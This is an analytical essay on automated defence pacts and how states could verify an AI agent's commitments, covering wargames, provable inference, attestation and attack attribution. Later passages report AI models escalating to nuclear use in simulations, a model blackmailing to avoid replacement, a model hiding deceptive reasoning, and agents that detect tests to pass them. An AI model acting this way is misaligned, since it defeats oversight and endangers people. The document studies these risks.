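*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research organisation RAND, used a wargame to explore how AI might affect deterrence. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had autonomous weapons. According to *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), RAND's interview with the lead author, Yuna Wong, the question behind the game was whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

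An account of the game's moves from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation shows how the crisis grew. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The Japanese and American forces then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a large missile attack on the two countries' fleets, which withdrew.

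RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Its analysis also suggested that escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. Japan and the United States had people make most decisions and put mostly machines in the field. This was less escalatory, but it left China with the initiative. A defender that leaves decisions to people may therefore have to react to an opponent that lets machines decide.

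This is one game, and different players might have produced a different war. Not every step was automatic, since Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable before they sank the submarine. The American side's confusion over the blockade gives some support to the case for published rules, because a readable program could have shown what the destroyer was there to do. The game is better evidence that autonomous forces can confuse people than that inspectable pacts would spread a war.

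The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* draws on the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. By its account, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes, and the market lost about $1 trillion. A large sale of futures contracts had set off trading programs, which rapidly sold to one another and deepened the fall. Human investors made it worse by selling too. The article calls the programs the main drivers of the crash but says the definitive cause remains elusive.

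The flash crash shows how programs that each do something reasonable can together produce a result that no owner wanted. But the trading programs were competing for profit, and no one had designed them to work as a group. Allies could test their programs together in advance, and they would have more reason to. Schwartz and Horowitz note in a study of automated nuclear threats that the stock market recovered, while nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

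### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave when making decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer test with newer models, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

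Claude escalated to battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident intensified an attack that was already extreme. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that no model chose all-out nuclear war, but Payne's paper records that Gemini chose it once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

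Payne found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other highly credible, which is awkward for supporters of verifiable commitments. In these games, though, a player was credible if it had done what it announced, and many of the announcements were threats. PACT's promise is more limited and includes staying at peace as long as nobody attacks. A challenger that believed this part would have less reason to strike first out of fear.

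The simulation can't show how pacts carried out by fixed code would behave. The models made a new decision every turn and could depart from what they had announced. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. The simulation also had only two players, so a war could not spread to allies. Researchers would have to run a set of fixed pacts to learn whether they would cascade.

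People who worry about automatic rules often want someone to decide afresh at each step, which is a poor safeguard if the decisions fall to an AI system that never chooses to concede, as happened in Payne's games. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) reports similar behavior in informal trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into spirals of move and countermove, though Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal. Together, these results suggest that a pact might sometimes be safer with fixed, narrow code than with a language model free to interpret it.

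### Certain retaliation may prevent the first strike

A cascade needs a first strike, and supporters of automatic commitments argue that guaranteed retaliation makes a first strike less likely. In the running example, a challenger that knows the defender will fight expects to lose 7 by attacking. If everyone can make this calculation, the only strikes left are accidents, misreadings and attacks by agents that don't care about the loss.

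In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 members of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia. About half then read an explicit nuclear threat that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out, and the rest read one that a computer would carry out automatically.

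People who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 11 percent of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically clear.

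In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz presented both threats to 117 members of Parliament. The members found the threats almost equally credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in each case, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

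This is modest evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, at least among survey respondents. But the threat in these experiments protected an invasion, so challengers could gain the same advantage. Suppose Russia's threat and NATO's promise to defend Estonia were both automatic. If Russian forces crossed the border, NATO's program would send strike aircraft, and Russia's program would then launch a nuclear weapon. Each side would have made its threat more believable by giving up the ability to stop. If either side failed to read or believe the other's program, both threats would be carried out.

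Retaliation also has to remain possible after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability of a state's forces to survive a first strike and respond. An automatic commitment to retaliate won't deter a challenger that expects to destroy the weapons that would carry it out.

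Even if automatic pacts prevent wars, they may make the remaining ones larger. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of war from 4 percent to 1 percent, but every war involves six agents instead of two. The pacts then reduce expected harm only if a six-agent war is less than four times as bad as a two-agent war. That may be true of a border clash with conventional weapons, but it is much harder to believe when a wider war could bring in nuclear powers.

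### Checking the pacts together

The narrow rule in the two-bloc example prevents two agents from joining the war without making retaliation against A1 any less certain. Allies could look for better rules of this kind before their pacts took effect. If all the programs were available, a joint check could work like this:

1. Choose a possible first strike and record the two agents now at war.
2. Run every agent's program on that record, and add any new pairs that begin fighting.
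3. Repeat the second step until no new pair appears.
4. Record how many agents are at war, then start again with a different first strike.

Each check must end, because six agents form only 15 pairs and every round adds at least one pair. There are 18 possible first strikes between the two blocs. All of them lead to a war among six agents under the broad rule, but a war among only four under the narrow rule with an agreed record.

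The check should also cover mistakes about who struck first. If each of the six agents can have a correct or an incorrect record, there are 64 combinations for each first strike, or 1,152 cases altogether. A computer could run these very quickly. Ten agents and 90 possible first strikes would give 92,160 cases, which is still a small number.

A joint check would reveal the weakness in the last row of the earlier table, but repairing it involves a tradeoff. If the programs kept allies out whenever the two blocs' records disagreed, a genuine dispute would remain a war between A1 and B1. The same rule would give an aggressor a reason to create a dispute, because A1 could attack B1 and falsify its own record to keep B2 and B3 from helping.

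The check also works only for the pacts that agents disclose. A secret pact between A2 and B3 could change the result, and an agent might have good reasons to hide it. Programs that use a large neural network to judge what counts as lawful defence would be even harder to check. The agents could test these programs on many imagined crises, but they couldn't be sure they had included the one that would happen. Joint checking is therefore most useful for simple rules, which are also the most likely to leave out something important.

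### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges limit cascades by pausing trading. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added breakers for individual shares after the flash crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. A treaty would require military AI systems to measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too quickly, offensive operations would pause or shrink while surveillance continued.

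The article acknowledges that nobody can halt every side on a battlefield at once, as an exchange can halt every trader. Its proposal therefore depends on every side installing the same breaker. The article also acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted without triggering the breaker, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats during a pause. It presents these risks as worth taking if a skirmish doesn't become a wider war.

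An alliance could put a breaker in its own pact without waiting for a treaty, but it would have to decide who controls the pause. If the defender controls it, the fear of abandonment returns. Suppose the defender can pause PACT for as long as it likes. If the challenger thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the defender will ever end the pause, it expects to gain 3 − 10 × 0.2 = 1 by attacking. The rule's text still sets p = 1, but the challenger acts as if p were 0.2, and the protected ally has every reason to do the same.

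Allowing a pause only with the ally's consent would help in some false alarms, because the ally usually knows whether it is under attack and could let the program stop if nothing had happened. But an ally that wanted a war could refuse. In the running example, even the cautious ally gains 4 from a war it provoked if the defender helps, so neither kind of ally could be relied on to consent.

A pause of fixed length is more promising. The program could wait twelve hours after the trigger, with nobody able to extend the delay, and then carry out the promise to fight unless the attack had stopped. Suppose the challenger has a 50 percent chance of completing its conquest during the pause, and the defender accepts the loss if it does. The challenger's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2, so the promise still deters it. An attack becomes worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time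 is above 70 percent. A pause of several days might be safe for a large country but not for a small island or a border town, which might fall within hours.

A fixed pause would also create a deadline, which may itself be dangerous. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a challenger with twelve hours before the defender joined the war would have a reason to attack harder during those hours.

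The fixed pause preserves deterrence only if the defender can't extend it. A hidden human override would give the defender control of the pause again, so the ally and the challenger would need evidence that there isn't one.

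## Whether an AI agent's commitment can be verified

A defender may be able to override its program even if the code contains no override. The defender could run different code on the day of the attack, send its forces orders by another route, or unplug the machine. The ally's fear of abandonment therefore depends on what it can learn about the machine, the weapons and the defender, as well as on the wording of the rule.

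### Four things a partner has to establish

Before relying on PACT, the ally and the challenger would need evidence that:

1. The program they inspected is the one that will run.
2. It governs every route by which the defender can act.
3. Nobody, including the defender's owner, can replace it or stop it.
4. The defender will still have the means to fight when the trigger comes.

A product can pass inspection and change afterwards. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing. A later firmware update made them reject the cartridges, but only after a delay of several months, which made the change harder to detect.

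The running example shows how much certainty each party needs. Suppose each of the four conditions has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, and the defender does the opposite of what PACT requires if any of them fails. After an unprovoked attack, the defender fights with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The challenger expects to lose about 3.6 by attacking, so the promise easily deters it. If the challenger attacks anyway, there is still a 34 percent chance that the defender abandons the ally.

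Restraining a bold ally takes more certainty than deterring a challenger. The means to fight don't affect the ally's decision, because a defender without them stays out anyway. If the other three conditions are each 90 percent likely to hold, the defender has a 0.73 probability of staying out of a war its ally provoked. The bold ally therefore puts f at 0.27 and expects to gain 0.7 by provoking a war. In this example, the bold ally has to be 80 percent sure that PACT will govern the defender, while the challenger has to be only 30 percent sure.

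The difference also has a physical cause. A defender can show that it will fight by binding enough of its forces to hurt the challenger, but to show that it will stay out, it has to bind all of them, including any undisclosed copy of the agent. Even with proof that one squadron will obey PACT, the ally can't tell whether the others will.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a computer that keeps code and data away from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can also vouch for a program to someone far away, a process called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the method, which in a defence pact would work like this:

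1. The ally sends the defender's machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of the code and settings with which the protected region started.
3. The ally checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches the code it inspected.

The random number stops the defender from sending an old report. If the checks succeed, the ally has evidence that the machine launched the approved program. The strength of that evidence depends partly on trust in the manufacturer, which could be a problem if the manufacturer is based in the defender's or challenger's country.

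Some researchers prefer attestation to a cryptographic proof because it requires much less computation, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). But a fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how to handle secret code by auditing it inside the protected region and using attestation to tie the findings to its fingerprint. A defender with a sealed threshold could use such an audit to show that the rest of its program was in order.

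Physical access is a more serious problem for a pact. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from trusted execution environments. Both require hands-on access to the machine. A well-guarded data centre offers some protection against intruders, but in an alliance the defender, whose promise is in doubt, owns the machine and can open it whenever it likes. If the extracted secrets included the key that signs the reports, the defender could produce valid reports for a program that wasn't running. A full repair would require new hardware.

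The allies could put the machine on neutral ground or guard it together. The defender would then have to trust the hosts and guards not to seize it, and the challenger would have an obvious target.

Even genuine attestation may not cover enough. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that the people who govern an AI agent need evidence of its capabilities as well as verified hardware. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. A similar monitor could show in peacetime that the defender's agent was keeping to its role, but not that it would fight, because nobody can observe that until a war starts.

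### Proofs of a model's computation

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip manufacturer. The defender publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It then supplies a proof with each answer that a model with those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to be practical for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if each token (a word or part of a word) needed a separate proof. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, so some of the improvement since then comes from avoiding repeated work.

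Two systems from 2026 show how far the resources needed for provable inference have fallen. The AI company Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
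| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proves that random choices followed the agreed seed | No | Yes |

The overhead ratios have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model used to test FlashProve. At FlashProve's average speed of 110 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

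The time and money needed for a proof are no longer a serious obstacle for a decision about war. Sable can prove a 4,096-token computation in about 93 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. That would be quick enough for a pact with a twelve-hour wait before entering a war, though too slow for intercepting a missile.

FlashProve and Sable both prove a modified version of the model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. They do this because ordinary models use approximate arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In Solberg's tests on one model, the whole-number version favoured the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The original might decide differently, so partners should test the version that will run in a crisis.

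Proofs could help with a published lottery. Sable can take its random seed from a number supplied by the other party and prove that the model's random choices followed it. FlashProve doesn't check random choices. It also lets a shortened reply pass as a complete one, so an order to fight "unless the attacker withdraws" could lose those last four words and still come with a valid proof.

The proof software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers verified their protocol with Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. But Help Net Security reports that the developers don't promise the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

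The largest limitation for an alliance is that a proof can verify the committed model's output only after the model has run. It can't make the defender run the model when the attack comes, or follow its output. If no proof arrives, the ally learns that its defender has abandoned it, but by then the information is little help. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes the related point that proving some code is safe doesn't show that the agent on the other end is running it.

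A partner might also want to know how the defender trained its model, in case a late round of training added an exception to the promise. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) takes roughly two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times longer than the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days, which would be practical for a state. But the proof would cover only the training that the defender disclosed.

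### Predicting what a neural network will do

Even if a partner knows exactly which network will run, it still has to predict how that network will act in a war. The obvious method is to test the network on imaginary crises. Kovařík and colleagues show how convincing such tests can look. In their example, an AI system has a 50 percent chance of having harmful aims, and if it does, it misbehaves on 1 percent of tasks. If it completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, the chance that it has harmful aims falls below 1 in 20,000.

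This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A system that could always recognise a test could pass all 1,000 whatever its aims, so the chance that it was harmful would still be 50 percent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A defender that wanted credit for a promise without having to keep it could similarly train its agent to fight in every simulated invasion but stay out of a real one.

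Interpretability research tries to explain a network's decisions by examining its inner workings, which could expose such a trick. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, because understanding how an agent makes decisions is different from predicting what it will do in a particular confrontation. Building the agent from separate modules would make each part easier to examine, but the agent might still use trustworthy parts for an untrustworthy purpose.

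A trusted third party could examine the agent. If the ally, the defender and the challenger built this arbitrator together, none of them could easily bias it in secret. But it would have to remain far more capable than the agents it judged, even as they improved. Leskelä points out that people have largely failed to understand even a worm with only 302 neurons, despite having much larger brains. The arbitrator might also cost more than the parties gained from more credible promises.

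An easier option is to rely on existing trust. Suppose the ally trusts a neutral agent because the two share much of their design, and the neutral agent trusts the defender after long experience with it. The ally could then check the defender's promise through the neutral agent. But this adds no new evidence about the defender, and a mistake or a bribe anywhere in the chain would undermine the result.

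If an agent lets a rival inspect a copy of it, as Clifton suggests, the rival has to know that the copy is genuine. Theories of program games usually assume that programs already have one another's true code, so they don't explain how a rival could know this. The defender could let inspectors read the code directly from the machine that is communicating with them, but that machine might be running a modified copy while the original was kept elsewhere. A copy might also detect that it was being inspected and hide what it would really do.

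More capable agents might find a way to prove that a copy is genuine, but they might also get better at making convincing fakes, and nobody knows which ability would improve faster. Inspection is also risky for an honest defender, because a rival with a full copy can search it for weaknesses.

Evidence from existing AI systems gives little reason to rely on a network's own judgement. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude 4 Opus, which resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal an extramarital affair, in 84 percent of cases when it expected a different model to replace it. They also report that when the AI company OpenAI penalised one of its models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs and kept the unwanted behaviour. An ally that relied on reading an agent's reasoning could therefore miss a plan to abandon it. These findings date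 from 2025 and concern general-purpose models, so an agent built for a narrow military role might behave better. But a foreign ally would usually know less about the agent than its developer does, and would need more confidence in it.

### Why a small rule-executor is easier to verify

The defender could avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the decision to a small, separate program. A neural network might still plan operations, but only the program could authorise the defender to enter a war, and the network could not change the program.

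The defender's part of PACT has only four cases, so an inspector can quickly run them all and see what the program will do in each. A neural network has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The Qwen3 models that Solberg tested have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which gives about 23 billion possible two-token inputs.

One of Solberg's tests shows how hard it is to rule out a problem in a network. The test looked for inputs that would make the whole-number versions of the models fail. It covered about 3.45 million tokens of real text, deliberately strange sequences and, for the Qwen3 models, every possible one-token input. None of them caused a failure in the final versions. Solberg warns that such an input could still exist, and that someone who knew the weights could search for one. The test also looked only for arithmetic failures, which are much easier to recognise than a bad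 decision about war.

A short program also suits the threat in a defence pact. Leskelä observes that many ways of verifying a commitment need the other side's cooperation. An ally will gladly cooperate because the promise protects it, but a challenger may refuse to examine the threat against it, and a threat it has never verified may not deter it. Simple devices are a partial exception, because a challenger that could decline to spend a year studying a neural network would have trouble claiming that it hadn't understood a few lines of code.

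The agent that set up the small program could still find a way round it, so the partners would need to check three things outside the program:

- **Its sensors.** Something has to tell the program who started the war. A defender that regretted its promise could blind its own sensors so that ORIGIN became "unclear". Under PACT, this would cut the chance that it fights from 100 percent to 50 percent.
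- **Its weapons.** The program's order has to reach forces that will obey it, and those forces need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. No proof about today's code shows that they will still have these in ten years.
- **Its owners.** They control the building, the electricity and the people who repair the machine.

The ally could check the forces by counting them regularly. If the defender's stocks fell below an agreed level, the ally would find out in peacetime, when it could still look for another defender. If the counts were public, the challenger would also learn when the defender was weak, so the defender might prefer the kind of conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

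Regular counts are less useful for verifying restraint. An inspector can confirm that ten promised aircraft exist, but it's much harder to confirm that the defender has no others outside the program's control. A bold ally might suspect that the defender would use hidden forces to rescue it from a war the ally had provoked, and the defender couldn't easily prove otherwise.

### The off-switch dilemma

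A state or developer that can stop its agent can also abandon its ally. If it gives up that power, it may have to fight in a war that the rule should not have covered. For example, the ally may have provoked its enemy in a way the rule doesn't list, or a sensor may have mistaken an accident for an attack.

Doubts about AI agents' reliability make this harder. An owner has the most reason to keep an off-switch when it can't be sure that its agent will stay within its authorised scope, but the ally wants proof that no such switch exists. Giving the decision to a small program reduces the risk that the agent will misbehave, but doesn't protect against a false attack report or a badly written rule.

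The ability to send software updates is also an off-switch, because the developer can use it to replace the promise with a different one. Without that ability, though, the developer can't repair a flaw that the challenger has found in the published code. The owner might also cut the link between the program and its weapons. If the weapons are set to stay idle when they lose contact, the owner can abandon its ally this way, but if they are set to attack, a broken cable can start a war.

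Keeping the switch doesn't always destroy deterrence, because the challenger only has to believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defender will fight. But the ally would be relying on a promise that the defender might well cancel.

One compromise would let the owner withdraw only in peacetime and only with long notice, perhaps a year. The owner could then leave a pact that no longer suited it, but could not back out once an attack had begun. The ally would have a year to find another defender, although the challenger might wait out the year. It wouldn't help an owner that discovered a mistake after the trigger.

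Another option is to keep the switch but penalize its use. Suppose that fighting after an unprovoked attack would leave the defender 5 worse off than standing aside. If a neutral party held a deposit of 6 that the defender would lose by pressing the switch, the defender would do better to fight. But if a false alarm threatened a nuclear war that would leave the defender 100 worse off, the defender would still press the switch and give up the deposit.

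The challenger might try to buy its way out. It gains 3 from attacking if the defender stays out, so it could pay the defender 2 to press the switch. The defender would save 5, receive 2 and lose 6, which leaves it 1 better off, and the challenger would keep 1. To rule out any such deal, the deposit would have to be at least 8, the 5 that the defender saves plus the 3 that the challenger gains. (This assumes that one party can pay another in the units of the example.)

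The neutral party also shouldn't give a forfeited deposit to the ally, because an ally could then stage an attack on itself and get either the defender's help or money. With a suitable deposit, the defender could still abandon its ally, but the ally and the challenger would know how much it would lose by doing so. They can also check a deposit far more easily than they can search for a hidden switch.

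## Whether the triggering event can be verified

PACT works only if ORIGIN is set correctly, so a defender that can't escape its promise may still fight the wrong war. As with checking the code, restraining a bold ally takes more certainty than deterring the challenger. The ally gains by provoking a war if the program labels more than 20 percent of provoked wars as unprovoked, while the challenger gains by attacking only if the program labels more than 70 percent of unprovoked wars as provoked.

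### Detection, attribution and provocation

The program has to determine whether an attack happened, who carried it out, and whether the ally provoked it. Detection and attribution are usually easy when an army openly crosses a border, but harder when the attackers hide who they are. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement. Attacks on computers are even harder to detect and attribute. William Lynn, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not.

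*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three errors, all of which have happened. One is a detection failure, in which the victim misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. Another is a false alarm, in which the victim sees an attack that didn't happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to imitate Russians.

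The remaining error is misidentification, in which the victim blames the wrong party. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq when it found intruders taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A program that acted on the first attribution would have started a war with Iraq.

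### Attackers who hide behind one another

The chance of blaming the wrong party depends partly on who else is attacking. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, one victim faces several possible attackers, sees an imperfect signal, and then decides whom to punish. (They call the victim "the defender", but it protects only itself.) The victim benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect only if it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty.

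If there are no false alarms, the chance that suspect i is guilty after a particular signal is

aᵢsᵢ ÷ (the sum of aⱼsⱼ over all suspects j),

where aᵢ is the chance that suspect i attacks when it has an opportunity, and sᵢ is the chance that its attack produces that signal. Suppose two suspects, X and Y, carry out attacks that look exactly alike, and each attacks in 10 percent of its opportunities. After an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If X starts attacking in 30 percent of its opportunities, the chance that Y is guilty falls to 25 percent. The victim is now less likely to punish Y, which gives Y a reason to attack more often too.

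A rise in one attacker's aggression therefore makes all of them more aggressive. "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," Wolitzky told MIT News. The effect is limited because a victim's suspicions depend on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. The suspect whose attacks increased most would attract the most suspicion. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

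Some attackers deliberately hide this way. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already an obvious suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. In an extension of the model, attackers are more likely to imitate a party that is aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. If a defence pact were aimed at one notorious challenger, anyone who could imitate that challenger could start a war between it and the defender.

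Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves if the victim has fewer false alarms, or if it misses some attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But deterrence can weaken if the victim detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or if it seeks too much certainty.

Better evidence about who attacked can do harm by letting more of the guilty escape. Suppose an alarm identifies the right attacker in 80 of 100 cases, and the defender fights whenever it is at least 60 percent sure. With only the alarm to go on, the defender is 80 percent sure each time, so it fights in all 100 cases. A new forensic test then sorts the cases into 60 in which the accused is 95 percent likely to be guilty and 40 in which the likelihood is 57.5 percent. The defender now fights only in the first 60. It attacks 3 innocent parties instead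 of 20, but 23 of the 80 guilty ones escape, and none did before. Attackers who know this have more reason to take the risk.

Baliga and colleagues find that a victim deters better if it can commit to a policy in advance, which favours verifiable programs. The best policy may still be to retaliate less when attribution is especially ambiguous. Their earlier article, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. Extra retaliation should also be directed at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones.

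Full transparency could leave a defender worse off. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds equilibria in which a defender that can't attribute attacks perfectly gains by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. A defender whose forces and program were open to inspection would lose that option.

### Letting several members vote

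Allies could reduce errors by combining their judgements. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) considers a coalition that jointly owns its weapons and votes on whether to retaliate. The voting rule works like a medical test and should come out positive after a real attack and negative otherwise.

Let R be the chance that the coalition retaliates after a real attack, B the attacker's benefit if nobody retaliates, and C its cost if the coalition does. The attacker expects (1 − R)B − RC, which is above zero when

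R < B ÷ (B + C).

The challenger in the running example has B = 3 and C = 7, so the threshold is again 0.3. The coalition also has a false retaliation rate, F, the chance that it retaliates when the accused party hasn't attacked.

If each of n members votes to retaliate after a real attack with probability d, and the rule requires t votes, then

R = the sum, for k from t to n, of (n choose k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

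The same formula gives F if the chance of a false alarm replaces d. Requiring more votes lowers both rates, so the coalition has to balance missed attacks against false retaliation.

Aambø simulated a four-member coalition under seven ways of weighting the votes and 14 sets of probabilities, and scored each weighting across all its possible voting thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Equal votes had the best average score, 0.932. Giving one member the whole decision had the worst, 0.719. Aambø compares that arrangement to NATO today, where the country that owns the weapons controls their use. Giving extra votes to members believed to be better informed helped when they were, but did harm when the coalition had misjudged them.

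Aambø then looked for the threshold with the largest gap between R and F. With equal votes, the best threshold was two of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, despite defining a majority as more than half. After leaving out one set of probabilities that was close to guesswork, Aambø found an average R of about 0.92 and an average F of about 0.12. An attacker would then need a benefit about 11.5 times its cost.

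The choice of threshold matters a great deal in a coalition of four where each member detects a real attack with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. Requiring two of the four to report an attack before retaliating came out best on R − F, the rate of retaliation against real attacks minus the rate of false retaliation. This is partly because R − F treats a false retaliation as no worse than a missed one, which few members of a nuclear coalition would accept. A false retaliation rate of 12 percent is alarming if retaliation means war.

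| Votes needed | True retaliation rate (R) | False retaliation rate (F) | Challenger's expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.998 | 0.344 | −6.98 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.973 | 0.052 | −6.73 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.819 | 0.004 | −5.19 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.410 | 0.0001 | −1.10 |

Two of four again has the largest gap between the rates. But unanimity already deters this challenger, because its R of 0.410 is above 0.3, and it makes false retaliation about 500 times less likely than two of four does. A challenger that gained 6 from an unanswered attack and lost 4 from an answered one would need an R of at least 0.6, so the coalition could require only three votes. The best rule therefore depends on how much deterrence the coalition needs and how much the ally fears abandonment, since under unanimity the coalition would fail to respond to 59 percent of real attacks.

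False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. Suppose the coalition votes on 100 suspicious incidents, five of which are attacks. If retaliation requires two votes, the coalition would on average retaliate correctly about five times and wrongly about five times. Requiring three votes would reduce those averages to about four and 0.4. Each wrongful retaliation could also set off the pacts of other allies.

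A vote in Aambø's model reflects both what a member has detected and whether it is willing to fight. Replacing the members with binding programs could remove the reluctance to fight, leaving only errors about the facts. The model also assumes that everyone votes honestly, which is doubtful if one of the four members is an ally that wants a war. If that ally always reports an attack and retaliation requires two votes, one false alarm among the other three is enough to trigger it, and the false retaliation rate rises from 0.052 to 0.271. The protected ally should therefore supply evidence but probably not vote.

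### When the voters make the same mistake

The very low false rate under unanimity comes from multiplying 0.1 by itself four times, which is valid only if the members' errors are independent. Aambø assumes independence for simplicity but calls it highly unlikely in a real coalition, whose members share intelligence and talk to one another.

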